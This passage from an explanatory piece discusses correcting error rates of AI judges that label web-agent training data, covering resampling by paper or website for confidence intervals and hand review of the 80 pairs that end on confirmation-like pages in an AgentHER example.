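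Smaller changes in those rates are harder to notice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the estimator to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers after people checked 164 pairs by hand, and acknowledges that this assumes the same error rates throughout. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are related. A developer of web agents could similarly resample whole websites or tasks. That makes the margin of error more realistic but doesn't correct for a judge that is unusually lenient about pages that look like confirmations. The developer needs to audit such pages separately and estimate error rates specific to them.

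Even a precise estimate corrects only a rate, without identifying which labels are wrong. To improve the training data, developers have to act on particular groups of pairs. In the earlier example, 50 of AgentHER's roughly 62 remaining errors were among 80 pairs that ended on confirmation-like pages. Dropping all 80 would raise precision from 97.1 to 99.4 percent, but it would also remove 30 valid pairs. A person could instead review all 80 in less than seven hours, at five minutes each, and keep the valid ones.
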